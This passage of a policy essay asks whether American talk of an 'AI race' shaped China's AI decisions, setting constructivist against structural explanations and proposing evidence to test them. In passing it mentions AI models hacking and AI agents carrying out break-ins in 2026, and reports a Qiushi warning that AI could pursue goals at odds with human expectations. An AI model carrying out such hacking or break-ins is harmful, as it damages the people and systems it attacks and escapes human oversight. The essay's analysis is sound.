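However, power alone doesn't explain which policies governments choose. Bradford and her colleagues argue that domestic law and politics matter too. For example, the American system makes export controls easier to adopt than large subsidies, and companies that lose sales push back against the controls. They think such pressures restrain escalation. Nvidia's success over the H20 chip fits this argument better than it fits a simple contest between two states.

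Späth also reports that freely available models usually catch up with the leading ones within months. If that continues, being first brings only a short advantage, and the belief that the winner takes everything must come from something else, possibly rhetoric.

### The case that talk of a race fulfils itself

Constructivists argue that governments act on what they believe about each other, and that public language helps form those beliefs. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes how this could work between the United States and China. Xiao argues that officials who believe one side's gain is the other's loss interpret precautions as attacks and any cooperative proposal as a concession. Xiao also sees a danger particular to AI, that officials who expect hostility may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act.

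An essay in the Cairo Review argues that an arms race towards AGI has already become a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which American fear of a Chinese lead produced the chip controls and the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Beijing might one day act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies using Taiwanese chips were close to AGI. The essay has better evidence for the effect of the controls than for the effect of the rhetoric, since China would have needed its own chips after October 2022 even if American officials had announced the controls in neutral language. The constructivist reading therefore depends on showing that race rhetoric helped to produce the controls.

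The strongest evidence for this reading is that China's plans did not match the American description of them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a practical tool (Chan 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

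The pattern is similar for funding. Zhipu AI, one of China's best-known developers, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese companies also had fewer advanced chips, so their modest spending may reflect limits on what they could buy as well as how much they wanted to spend.

Beijing takes AI seriously. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, counts 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan released in March, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and reports a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. He thinks both governments believe that the country with the most powerful AI will win economically and militarily. But China's leaders put more emphasis on wide use that they can monitor, and they worry most about threats to their own rule. In September the minister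 of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China".

Two months later there were signs of change. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

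Both readings can explain this change. A constructivist would say that years of American talk about superintelligence persuaded Chinese leaders to take it seriously. A structuralist would point to what American models did in 2026, including Mythos's hacking and the break-ins by AI agents. The *Qiushi* article describes a danger to humanity, not the prize for China that a prophecy of a race would lead one to expect. But it doesn't call for slowing down, so China may become more cautious and also invest more.

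American rhetoric about AI doesn't always alarm Chinese readers. After Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao replied in a Chinese policy journal that heavy spending on AI had not yet raised productivity much outside the technology industry (*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Jiang treated the new name as a distraction from economic problems, not as a threat.

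### Data that would identify the effect

The most useful data would be a dated record of American speeches, American technical advances and Chinese decisions, such as approving talks, pooling computing power or funding very large training runs. Speeches and advances often coincide, so the most informative periods are those with only one of them. Evidence that Beijing responds to new models but not to speeches would support the structural reading, while a change in Chinese policy after a belligerent speech in a month without technical advances would support the constructivist one.

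A politician who attacks China the day after a military incident may be reacting to the incident, which would affect Beijing too. Speeches timed by an election calendar or a hearing scheduled months earlier are less likely to have this problem, so they are better for isolating the effect of rhetoric. Researchers could also compare how several capitals, such as Beijing, London and New Delhi, react to the same American speech. If only Beijing became less cooperative, the effect would depend on rivalry, but if all of them did, the rhetoric would be harmful even without it.

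Any such study would need to measure rivalry before the speech, using evidence other than speeches, such as tariffs or military encounters. A measure taken afterwards could include the speech's effect and so hide it, as in the invented example.

Private records would be better still, because the trust dilemma depends on what each government expects the other to do. Intelligence assessments from before and after the 2025 Action Plan could show whether Chinese officials came to expect less American restraint, and whether they cited the plan's language or the data centers American companies were building. Historians of the 1963 test ban waited decades for such documents, but researchers could interview the officials who prepared the AI talks much sooner and ask what their governments would have offered if the other side had spoken differently.
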